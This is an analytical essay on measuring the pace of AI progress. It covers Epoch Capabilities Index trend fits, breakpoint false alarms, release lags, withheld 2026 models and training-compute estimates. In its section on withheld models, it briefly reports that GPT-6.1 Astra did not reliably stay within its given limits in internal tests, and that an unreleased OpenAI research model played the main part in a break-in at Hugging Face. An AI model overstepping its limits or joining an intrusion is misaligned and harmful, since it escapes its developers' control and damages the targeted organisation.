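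Each curve needs four or five points to make predictions, so Epoch began its predictions in January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. It measured the errors for the next release and over 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and decided in advance that the six-month errors would count most. For the two versions based on individual releases, it also calculated daily errors so that a month with many releases wouldn't dominate the average.

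Epoch then checked whether the ranking depended on a few data points. It removed one model at a time, or, for daily series, one block of days covering a tenth of the series, and ranked the curves again after each removal. It also counted a curve among the best performers if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch calls this technique approximate, and it doesn't yield a formal significance level.

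Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Overall, separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in scores and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On individual measures, several accelerating curves predicted about as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. The broad conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

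WeirdML showed no acceleration, because a single straight line predicted it best. One possible reason is that WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup developers haven't recently focused on in training. Another is that the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little for a reliable test. The study doesn't establish which explanation is right. If it is the first, the acceleration is narrower than the other measures suggest, but if it is the second, WeirdML provides little evidence either way.

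Epoch also cautions that the three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these subjects, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct results. Work that is harder to check may not have sped up. The word "reasoning" covers several changes that arrived within a few months of each other, including more computation per answer and heavier use of reinforcement learning, so the study can't isolate a cause.

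The ECI and the time horizon both show an acceleration in 2024, but this agreement could come from a shared measurement artefact. The essay *General capability* points out that people design benchmarks in response to the models they have. The WeirdML result is compatible with an artefact, and equally compatible with a real acceleration in the skills that developers train hardest. A real acceleration seems the more natural reading, since Epoch found the acceleration in those skills.

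The winning curve puts reasoning models on a separate line, which nobody in early 2024 could have known to do, so its success partly reflects hindsight. Six of the eight curves are either straight or accelerating, so only the reasoning split and the broken line can represent a slowdown. An analyst reusing this design to look for a slowdown should add a curve that flattens out.

### Putting a date on the change

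An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, let the data choose the date. It covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 set records, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint T:

score = a + bt + c × max(0, t − T)

The slope is b before the breakpoint, T, and b + c after it, so the speed-up is the ratio (b + c)/b. Epoch tried 5,000 values of T, leaving out the first and last tenth of the period, and chose 8 April 2024 because it gave the smallest squared errors. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85.

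Epoch tested these estimates by resampling the data with replacement and refitting the lines. The 90% interval ran from 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. The acceleration therefore looks fairly secure, but its size is uncertain.

The interval for the date of the change ends before the first reasoning models came out, which counts against the idea that they caused it. The shape of the curve may explain this. Epoch AI's newer fit uses separate lines, and the reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the other one. The two segments of a broken line have to meet, so they can only approximate such a jump by bending earlier and climbing more steeply. The broken line has an earlier date and a slightly steeper later slope than the newer fit.

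A bend adds parameters, so Epoch also compared the curves with and without one using AIC and BIC, scores that penalise each extra parameter. Lower scores are better. The bend reduced the AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. Across 2,000 resampled datasets, the curve with the bend had the lower AIC 90% of the time and the lower BIC about 80% of the time.

These scores probably overstate the evidence for a bend. Epoch counted the breakpoint as one extra parameter, but searching through 5,000 dates gives more chances of a lucky fit than estimating one ordinary slope. With 17 points, each extra parameter adds about 2.8 to the BIC. If the breakpoint counted as three parameters instead of one, the broken line's BIC would be 52.7, and the single straight line would score better. The AIC would still favour the broken line, which would score 47.6. The ECI records alone are therefore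 moderate evidence for a bend.

METR's time horizon shows a similar break. Epoch AI found that its growth accelerated by 40% in October 2024. The forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* removed a random fifth of METR's data points a few thousand times and used the Bayesian information criterion to compare a broken line with a single line. The broken line scored clearly better, though the post acknowledges that METR's method could have produced the break.

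### False alarms

Ho and colleagues measured how often searching for a breakpoint produces a false positive. They simulated histories of AI progress with known rates, generated benchmark scores from them, and applied the ECI method to the scores. A typical history had 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks, with each model tested on a quarter of the benchmarks. They then fitted a broken line to the record-setting models and declared an acceleration if the slope ratio passed a threshold.

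When the true rate never changed, the method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Suppose an analyst believes there is a 20% chance that the pace of progress has doubled, and assumes the test would always detect a doubling. A positive result would raise that estimate to only about 40%, because false positives would still outnumber true ones. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study.

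On the real data, the search found a breakpoint in April 2024 and a slope ratio of 1.95, just below the threshold of 2 used to identify an acceleration. Whether the ratio falls slightly above or below 2 does not settle whether progress accelerated.

The best protection is to choose the date and the threshold before seeing the data. Someone who wants to know whether progress slows in 2027 can write down now which series to use, when the comparison starts and how large a drop would count as a slowdown. It's too late to do this for past data, but the date of an outside event, such as the release of the first reasoning models, is still a better choice than the date that gives the best fit.

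### Slopes from a table of records

Many claims about pace come from a simpler calculation that takes two models and divides the difference in their scores by the time between them. Epoch's September 2026 table shows how misleading the result can be.

GPT-4 scored 126.19 on 14 March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.00 on 20 June 2024, a gain of 3.81 points in 1.27 years, or 3.0 points a year. In the later period, o1-mini scored 136.64 on 12 September 2024 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.71 on 23 April 2026, a gain of 25.07 points in 1.61 years, or 15.6 points a year. Progress appears to have become about five times faster by this comparison, while fitted lines give ratios of roughly two.

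Most of the difference comes from GPT-4, which was far ahead of its time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it topped the index for roughly a year, longer than any model since, until Claude 3 Opus beat it by 0.3 points. Epoch's fitted line for non-reasoning models, which uses all ten non-reasoning records, rises by 6.4 points a year. GPT-4 lies 3.2 points above that line and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lies 1.1 points below it. A slope drawn between the two models therefore understates progress relative to the line by 4.3 points over 1.27 years, or 3.4 points a year. This is the whole gap between the line's 6.4 points a year and the 3.0 given by the two models alone.

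Fitting a line reduces the influence of an outlier but doesn't remove it, and the influence is greater when the outlier is the earliest point. Without GPT-4, the fitted slope rises from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year.

| Method | Earlier rate | Later rate | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoints: GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro | 3.0 | 15.6 | 5.2 |
| Separate fitted lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models | 6.4 | 14.2 | 2.2 |
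| The same lines without GPT-4 | 10.8 | 14.2 | 1.3 |
| Epoch AI's broken line, with data from December 2021 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 |
| Ho and colleagues' broken line, in their own units | 0.35 | 0.69 | 1.95 |

There's no obviously correct way to treat GPT-4. It was a real model, and the public frontier barely moved for a year after it. Leaving it out starts the line in February 2024, just after that pause, so the line covers only a year of rapid catching up. Starting earlier avoids the problem by including both the jump to GPT-4 and the pause. Epoch's broken line does this, but Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

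GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with Epoch's 90% interval running from 120.8 to 130.1. Depending on where in that range the true value lies, the slope from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet could be anything from zero to 7.3 points a year. A speed-up of 1.3 to 2.2 times is a fair reading of these records.

### Short windows

The opposite mistake is to compare two models released close together. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.3 Codex scored 156.2 in February 2026, a rate of 12.5 points a year. The rate was 26 points a year from GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-5.5 Pro in April, and 6 from GPT-5.5 Pro to Claude Fable 5 in June. Someone relying on these comparisons could have concluded that the pace of progress doubled in April and fell sharply in June.

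Nothing so dramatic happened. All these models lie within two points of Epoch's straight line for reasoning models, which rises by 14.2 points a year throughout. Records typically scatter around that line by about 1.2 points. A slope between two records picks up the scatter of both, so its standard error is roughly

1.2 × √2 ÷ years between the models

Over the eleven weeks between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.5 Pro, the standard error of the slope is nearly 8 points a year, so the apparent rate of 26 points a year is only one and a half standard errors above the long-run rate. Someone also picked that window because it looked unusual, which weakens the evidence further. Over two years, the standard error falls to 0.8 points a year. As a rule of thumb, a slope calculated over less than six months of ECI records isn't worth quoting.

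### How long a halved slope would take to show

Suppose the pace halved on 9 June 2026, the date of the latest record in Epoch's September fit. The frontier would then gain 7.1 points a year instead of 14.2, and fall behind the earlier trend by about 0.6 points a month.

Epoch AI publishes a band around the line, and 90% of new records should fall within that band. The band allows for both the scatter and the uncertainty in the scores. Its lower edge is 3.0 points below the line in June and 3.7 points below by December. After three months the shortfall would be 1.8 points, well inside the band. The shortfall would reach the lower edge in mid-December, just over six months after the slowdown began.

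Even then the evidence would be weak. Only about half of new records would fall below the band, and one in twenty would do so even without a slowdown. A careful analyst would wait for another low record. Since September 2024 a new record has come every seven or eight weeks on average, but records would presumably become rarer if progress slowed. It would more realistically take eight months to a year before anyone could be confident.

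A gradual slowdown is harder to detect. If the pace fell evenly over a year, from 14.2 to 7.1 points, and then stayed there, the frontier would take about 13 months to drop out of the band, assuming the band kept widening at the same rate.

Ho and colleagues report faster detection in their simulated histories. Their method found a doubling of the pace within two to three months when all models accelerated and noise was moderate. The two results are closer than they seem, because a doubling moves the frontier away from the old line by 14.2 points a year and a halving by only 7.1. A gap of the same size therefore takes twice as long to build up after a halving, or four to six months. Their method also gains speed by allowing a high rate of false alarms. Noise affected detection time most. Raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on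 average. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of models accelerated, but by much less.

METR's time horizon wouldn't give an earlier warning. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated that horizons were doubling every 3.5 months among recent models, and sketched a slowdown in which they return to the older rate of one doubling every seven months. Seven months into that slowdown, the horizon would have doubled instead of quadrupled, leaving it at half of what the faster trend predicted. But METR's range for GPT-5, in the figures Epoch AI used, ran from 67 to 271 minutes around an estimate of 137, a factor of two in each direction. The range for Claude Opus 4.5 was wider, from 109 to 1,225 minutes. Models share some of this error because they attempt the same tasks, so comparisons between them are somewhat better than the ranges suggest. Still, a single new horizon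 would be weak evidence of a slowdown for most of its first year.

All these delays start from the date when the slowdown reaches released models, so any release lag comes on top of them.

### Series made only of records

Most of the trend lines above include only record-setting models. This is reasonable because the question is how fast the best models improve, and a weak new model doesn't lower the frontier. But using only records also causes problems.

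A running maximum tends to select scores that are too high by chance. Imagine ten models with the same true capability, each measured with a random error of about 1.5 points, which is a little less than the ECI's usual uncertainty. The first model sets a record by default. The second has a one in two chance of beating it, the third has a one in three chance of beating both, and so on, which adds up to an average of about 2.9 records. The highest score will on average be 2.3 points too high. At the current rate, that error is equivalent to two months of progress, even though the models did not improve.

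A constant upward error wouldn't affect the slope, but this error grows when companies release more models, because each release is another chance for a lucky score. With twenty equally capable models, the highest score would be about 2.8 points too high, half a point more than with ten. That difference is small over two years but could matter over a few months.

Counting records is a much worse way to test for a change in pace than fitting a line to their scores. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the ECI has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the typical model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Judging by time at the top, the field seems to be moving about seven times as fast as it did under GPT-4, but the fitted slopes at most roughly doubled. Closer competition can explain much of the difference, since several companies of similar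 strength will overtake each other often even if each improves slowly. A count also gives GPT-5 Pro's 0.3-point lead over GPT-5, which is well within the error, the same weight as o1's 6.0-point lead over o1-mini.

A simple check is to refit the line to a group of models chosen without regard to their scores. Epoch's named releases are such a group, and in the April study they led to the same broad conclusions as the records.

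### The public trend in late 2026

Epoch AI's newest trend uses ECI data from 1 September 2026. A straight line fitted to the 13 records set by reasoning models between September 2024 and June 2026 rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for the earlier, non-reasoning records. Epoch AI fitted only straight lines, so it did not test whether the rate had changed again since 2024. But the two latest records, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, both lie slightly above the reasoning line and show no sign of a slowdown by June.

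A pause over the summer could have been mistaken for a slowdown. After Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, no model set a record for twelve weeks, compared with the usual seven. GPT-6 Astra then came out on 3 September and scored 166, close to the 165.3 predicted by the trend line.

The line predicts about 168 for early November (90% range 164 to 174) and 170 for 1 January 2027 (166 to 176). Globaia's dashboard, which draws on Epoch's data, puts the latest record at 174 but doesn't name the model. The most likely candidate is Claude Fable 5.2, which beat GPT-6 Astra on several benchmarks, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

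A score of 174 in November can't safely be compared with the September chart, where it would be at the very top of the predicted range and would suggest that progress had sped up again. Globaia gives GPT-4's score in March 2023 as 122, but Epoch's September table has 126.2. Either Globaia has used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 121.9 in September, or Epoch has since re-estimated the scores. If Epoch has re-estimated them, the whole series may have stretched, and part of the apparent gain since Astra would be a change of scale. To find out, an analyst would have to download all the scores again on one day and refit the line. Even then, one high record would not be enough to establish a new rate.

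## Reading release counts, release delays and withheld models

Analysts who track capability over time usually date each score by the day the public could first use the model. The company chooses that day. It can split one improvement across several small releases, hold back a finished model for months, or never release it. These choices change the pace that outsiders see, even if the research behind the models hasn't changed.

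### More releases without a faster frontier

Developers release flagship models much more often than they did in 2023. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts flagship text and reasoning models from seven developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot), starting with GPT-4 in March 2023. The seven released 8 in the rest of 2023, on average 38 days apart, and 24 in 2025, on average 14 days apart. In the first half of 2026 they released 23, roughly one every eight days.

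Growth in the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) did not speed up to match. The table below compares Segreto's counts with the rise in the best score during each period, calculated from Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

| Period | Flagship releases | Average gap | Rise in best ECI score | Points per release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12 | 29 days | 16.5 | 1.4 |
| 2025 | 24 | 14 days | 12.4 | 0.5 |
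| January to June 2026 | 23 | 8 days | 7.4 | 0.3 |

Releases doubled between 2024 and 2025, but the frontier gained less in 2025 than in 2024. This is largely because OpenAI released o1, which alone added 6 points, on 17 December 2024. If OpenAI had released it three weeks later, the frontier would have gained 10.5 points in 2024 and 18.4 in 2025, a sharp acceleration instead of an apparent slowdown. The comparison between 2025 and early 2026 has no such jump near the boundary between the two periods. At an annual rate, releases nearly doubled again, from 24 to 46, but the frontier's gain rose only from 12.4 to 14.8 points.

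Releases have increased partly because more companies are competing. If seven companies each release a flagship every 98 days, the field produces one every 14 days on average without any company working faster. Segreto notes that OpenAI and Anthropic started in March 2023 and the others followed, so the later years include releases from companies that had few or none in the first year.

Companies also split their gains across more releases. The ECI record rose 6.0 points in the 96 days between 12 September and 17 December 2024, in one step from o1-mini to o1. It rose 3.5 points in the 84 days between 11 December 2025 and 5 March 2026, in two steps, from GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.3 Codex and then to GPT-5.4 Pro. The later period had twice as many new records, even though the gain in points per year was about a third lower.

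Many releases aren't meant to raise the frontier. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. On version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Sol scored 57, about the same as September's GPT-6 Astra, but cost $1.01 per task instead of $6.24. This sixfold fall in cost within eleven weeks is progress that a series of record scores doesn't capture. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, roughly five points above its predecessor, but didn't set a record either because Claude Fable 5.2 had already reached 65.

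### Counting changes of lead

According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, and the longest leads after that were o1's (98 days), o1-mini's (96) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (84). Epoch counted 17 changes of lead by treating any higher score as a new lead, and it acknowledges that some leads would last longer if it required a statistically significant difference.

The September scores allow a rough test of how much this matters. The table starts from GPT-4 and counts a new leader only if it beats the previously counted leader by a minimum margin.

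| Minimum margin | Changes of lead, February 2024 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Any | 17 |
| 1 point | 13 |
| 2 points | 9 |

A small change in the margin the analyst picks can nearly halve the count, even though the frontier rose by the same 36.3 points regardless.

Revised estimates also change which models took the lead. In the data behind Epoch's count, Claude Fable 5 never led because it scored 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3. In the September edition, Fable 5 took the lead with 162.5 against 161.7. That edition also dates Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that ended o1's lead, to 31 March 2025 instead of 25 March, which would lengthen o1's lead from 98 days to 104.

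### How a delay changes the measured rate

Delays call for more care than counts, because they affect the slope itself. Let I(t) be the internal frontier at time t and L(t) the release lag. The public frontier at time t is then whatever the developers had a lag earlier:

P(t) = I(t − L(t))

Taking the rate of change of both sides gives

public rate = internal rate × (1 − growth rate of the lag)

The growth rate of the lag is the number of months it lengthens per month of calendar time. If the lag is constant, its growth rate is zero and the two rates are equal. The next table applies this to an internal frontier that rises by a steady 14.2 points a year.

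| Change in the lag over a year | Public rate, points per year |
|---|---|
| Three months shorter | 17.8 |
| None | 14.2 |
| One month longer | 13.0 |
| Three months longer | 10.7 |
| Six months longer | 7.1 |

The apparent slowdown lasts only as long as the lag keeps growing. For a steady pace to look halved for two years, the lag would have to grow by a year. Shortening the lag can distort the apparent pace less, because the lag can't fall below zero. If developers with a lag of three and a half months began releasing every model immediately, the public frontier would gain about 4 extra points and then advance at the internal rate again.

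The formula uses the internal rate from one lag earlier, so a slowdown in research appears in the public series only after that lag.

Strictly speaking, the lag changes every day. While no new model comes out, the best public model falls a day further behind each day, so the lag grows by one day per day and the public rate is zero. On the day of a release the lag drops back. An analyst should therefore apply the formula between two releases:

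public rate = internal rate × (1 − change in lag / time between releases)

GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra show how large the effect can be. OpenAI released them 392 days apart, on 7 August 2025 and 3 September 2026. GPT-5's ECI is 150, and Epoch AI's September 2026 page on Astra gave the newer model 167, one point more than Lee reported. That gain of 17 points in 392 days is a rate of 15.8 points a year. If OpenAI had held Astra for another six months (182 days), the same gain would have been spread over 574 days, and the measured rate would have been 10.8 points a year. The formula gives the same result, since the extra lag is 31.7% of the longer interval and 15.8 × 0.683 is 10.8. An analyst would have reported a slowdown of nearly a third, even though Astra's abilities were the same.

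That calculation follows one company, but in a series for the whole field, rivals would have filled most of the gap. The site 9to5Mac reported the release of Claude Fable 5.1, which had an ECI of 164, on 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's. From GPT-5 to Fable 5.1, the public frontier gained 14 points in 390 days, or 13.1 a year. A delay by one company therefore lowers the public series by at most that company's lead over the next-best public model, which was two or three points here. The bias would be large only if the leading companies held models back at the same time. They might well do so if they share a reason, and in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all restricted access to strong models because of what those models could do in cyberattacks.

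### How long the lags have been

Developers rarely publish when they first used a model, but OpenAI stated in GPT-4's system card that training finished in August 2022, about seven months before the model's release on 14 March 2023.

The best-documented recent case is Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, staff began using an early version widely on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic published the card 42 days later, on 7 April, and offered the model only to selected partners. Claude Fable 5, which the newsletter *AI #172* described as a Mythos-class model, was released to the public on 9 June, 105 days after staff began using the early Mythos Preview widely. This interval measures how long a class of ability took to reach the public rather than the delay for a single model,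 because the February version was an early one and Fable 5 may be better than it was.

Other dates show only the minimum time a model existed before its release. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, according to Epoch AI's table. Reuters reported on 7 August 2026 that OpenAI had paused some internal work on Astra, so the model existed at least 27 days before its release. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted access on 30 September (Business Today, *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, October 2026). Its chief executive announced wide availability on 13 October (Financial Express, *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Argon's successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, went to a limited group of cyber defenders on 28 October and to paying users on 10 November (Newsbricks, *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities*, 2026).

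| Model | Start of the interval | End of the interval | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of training | Public release | About 7 months |
| o3 | Announcement | Public release | 117 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First wide internal use | Public release of Fable 5 | 105 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | First report of internal work | First release to customers | At least 27 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Restricted announcement | Public release | 13 days |
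| Gemini 4 Carbon | Restricted release | Public release | 13 days |

The intervals in the last column fall from seven months to two weeks, but they aren't comparable because they start at different stages of a model's life. Training ends before wide internal use begins, and internal use normally comes before any customer gets access. The 13 days for Argon omit whatever time Google spent using it beforehand. That time was probably substantial, since Google reported at launch that its engineering teams had increased their agent-written code submissions by more than 35% with the model. To correct a slope, an analyst needs to know whether the lag is growing or shrinking, and these six cases can't show which.

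They do show how much depends on the choice of date. If o3 is dated by its release, the frontier rose by 17.6 points a year from o1-mini to o3 and by 9.5 from o3 to GPT-5. If it is dated by its announcement, those rates become 38 and 4.7. The announcement date would also cut o1's lead from 98 days to three, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 2.4 points less than o3, would never have led. The announcement date isn't necessarily more accurate, though, because Epoch's score is for the version that OpenAI released in April, and the version it announced in December may have been weaker.

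### Models held back in 2026

Several developers restricted, delayed or dropped strong models in 2026. The table gives the position in the second half of November.

| Model | What the developer did | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Offered it to selected partners in April | No general release; Fable 5 followed in June |
| AI co-mathematician (Google DeepMind) | Announced it in May | Unreleased in Epoch's mid-2026 data |
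| Internal research model (OpenAI) | Never intended to release it | No release reported |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro (Google) | Dropped its release plans in September | Gemini 4 took its place |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Delayed it for security work, then began with selected organisations | Public since September, with limits on cyber tasks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Shelved its planned October release | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
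| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Restricted it at first | Public since 13 October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Gave it first to cyber defenders | Public since 10 November |

It matters why a company holds a model back. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. Its published safety policy did not require this, so outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the policy. In this case, the best public models were clearly less capable than the best internal ones.

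OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given. This is not evidence either way on whether it was much more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Mynavi News describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the successor to GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI seems to have skipped 6.1.

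Gemini 3.5 Pro is the most ambiguous case. The News International's *Google's flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* reports that Google announced in September that it no longer planned to release the model, but gives no reason. Google's best public ECI score hadn't risen since February, when Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 154.6. Its Flash models released in May and July scored 154.4 and 154.1. Google may have chosen not to release a stronger model, or it may have dropped Gemini 3.5 Pro because the model wasn't good enough, in which case the flat scores reflect a real stall at Google. A withheld model therefore isn't necessarily a hidden advance.

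There is some direct evidence that OpenAI has models outsiders can't test. Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian newspaper article on Astra's launch, reports that an internal research model never meant for the public played the main part in July's break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI also credited an unreleased model with the mathematics manuscripts it published in October. These two models can't be charted because they have no public scores.

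Dropping a version affects the number of releases more than the measured rate of improvement. On the Artificial Analysis index, the Astra series rose from about 57 to 62 in the 75 days between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2. Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra in October would probably have split those five points between two releases, but the average rate of improvement from September to November would have been the same. A withheld model distorts the trend only until its developer or a rival releases something at least as good.

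Staged releases can also make upgrade cycles look shorter than they are when restricted and public release dates are mixed. Carbon's restricted release came 28 days after Argon's, and its public release also came 28 days after Argon's. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* presented Carbon as a sign of shorter upgrade cycles because it appeared two weeks after Argon. That interval runs from Argon's public release to Carbon's restricted one, which made Google look twice as fast.

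Whether Carbon ever held the record also depends on which release date is used. It scored 59 on version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Carbon led for 13 days if restricted access counts, but it never led if only public access does, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 earlier on the day that Carbon reached the public, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*.

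### Correcting a series for delays

The most direct correction is to date each model by its first internal use. A company can publish this date without revealing anything about a model's size or design, as Anthropic did in its card for Mythos Preview. Where the date is missing, an analyst can use the date of the earliest evidence that the model existed and mark it as the latest possible start. Analysts can then fill in the record of the internal frontier in hindsight, as later releases show what companies already had.

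On 24 February 2026, the highest public ECI score was 156.2, for GPT-5.3 Codex, so the internal frontier was at least that high. If the early Mythos Preview was already as capable as Fable 5, Anthropic had a model at about 162.5, more than six points above any public model, though the gap was smaller if the preview was weaker. Other developers may have had even stronger unreleased models, so the public data give a minimum for the internal frontier that day but no maximum.

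Restricted models should have their own line in a capability series. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, distinguish between open weights, access for any paying developer and access for trusted users only. To estimate how much harm a model could enable, they assign more exposure to wider access. A capability series needs the categories only to place each model on the right line. It doesn't need the exposure weights, because a model's capability doesn't depend on who can use it. Epoch AI's data already include an accessibility label, with values such as "API access" and "Unreleased".

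Charts that don't plot released and restricted models separately can track different frontiers. METR's time horizons include an early version of Mythos Preview, which Epoch's table lists without an ECI score. In the spring of 2026, METR's chart therefore included a restricted model that the ECI did not, and a difference between the two could have come from access alone.

When the lags are unknown, the honest result is a range. Turning the formula round gives

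internal rate = public rate / (1 − change in lag / time between releases)

If the lags for GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra were each between 27 and 105 days, they could differ by up to 78 days in either direction, or 20% of the 392-day interval. With a public rate of 15.8 points a year, the internal rate could then be anywhere from 13.2 to 19.8, before allowing for errors in the scores. If either lag could have been as long as GPT-4's seven months, the range widens to roughly 11 to 30.

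A longer comparison narrows the range because the possible change in lag stays the same while the interval grows. Over four years, 78 days is about 5% of the interval, and a public rate of 15.8 would imply an internal rate between 15.0 and 16.7. Release delays are therefore a serious problem for claims about the past year but a minor one for claims about the period since GPT-4.

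## Estimating hidden compute, architecture and efficiency gains

A series of dated scores shows how fast capability is rising but not why. Developers can improve a model by using more compute for training, by training more efficiently, or by letting the model compute for longer before it answers. Predicting whether progress will continue requires separating these sources of improvement, because money and chips can run short while methods keep improving, or vice versa. The key quantity is each model's training compute, which the leading developers no longer publish. Outside estimates for GPT-4.5 differ by a factor of about 60.

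### Three ways to estimate training compute

The most direct estimate uses the formula from the GPT-3 paper, with one adjustment for newer designs:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are those used to process any one token. In GPT-3, all parameters were active. A comment on the forum post *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead* gives figures of 37 billion active parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens for the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which imply 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. This method leaves little room for error when the developer publishes both numbers, which is why Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP rates its figure for Llama 3.1-405B (3.8 × 10²⁵) as high-precision.

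If the developer hides the model's size, the hardware may provide another route:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of the time waiting for data or for each other. For example, 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running for 90 days, perform 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation and 2.3 × 10²⁶ at 30%. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from its hardware and training time. For Mistral Large it had only the training cost, so it used the rental price of chips to convert that cost into compute. Estimates based on cost can be very imprecise. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which could mean anything from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0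 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

When neither route is available, analysts can make a rough estimate of compute from benchmark scores, because models trained with more compute tend to score higher. Epoch AI took models with known compute and fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. For a model with undisclosed compute, it used the curves to convert each benchmark score into a compute estimate and took the median. Training methods improve over time, so older models tend to need more compute to reach the same score. Including them would have made the estimates too high, so Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

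Epoch AI checked this imputation by leaving out models whose compute it knew and estimating their compute from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The table shows the models that Epoch AI left out one at a time.

| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Imputed compute (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 times too high |
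| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 times too low |

These are all open-weight models, because estimates can be checked only where the true values are known. The error for closed models could be larger, and nobody outside the companies can measure it.

High scores are particularly hard to convert into compute estimates. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues calculate in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) that, under a standard scaling law, halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times more training compute. By that rule, a model that scores 91% used about twice as much compute as one that scores 90%, so a single point of noise in the score can double the estimate.

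Epoch AI doesn't apply the method to reasoning models. Their scores depend partly on how much compute they use while answering, so the curve for ordinary models doesn't hold for them. Epoch lists o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as probably above 10²⁵ FLOP but gives no specific figures. Since reasoning models have set every ECI record since September 2024, imputation can't be used for the models that matter most for measuring pace.

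### How a hidden design misleads

The word "active" in the formula matters because many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of the network's many sub-networks, called experts. Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token. An analyst who puts the total into the formula overstates the training compute about 21 times. If the model had trained on 20 trillion tokens (an invented figure), the estimate would be 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of the correct 5.9 × 10²⁴. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models above 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risks, so in this example the mistake would wrongly place the model above the legal threshold.

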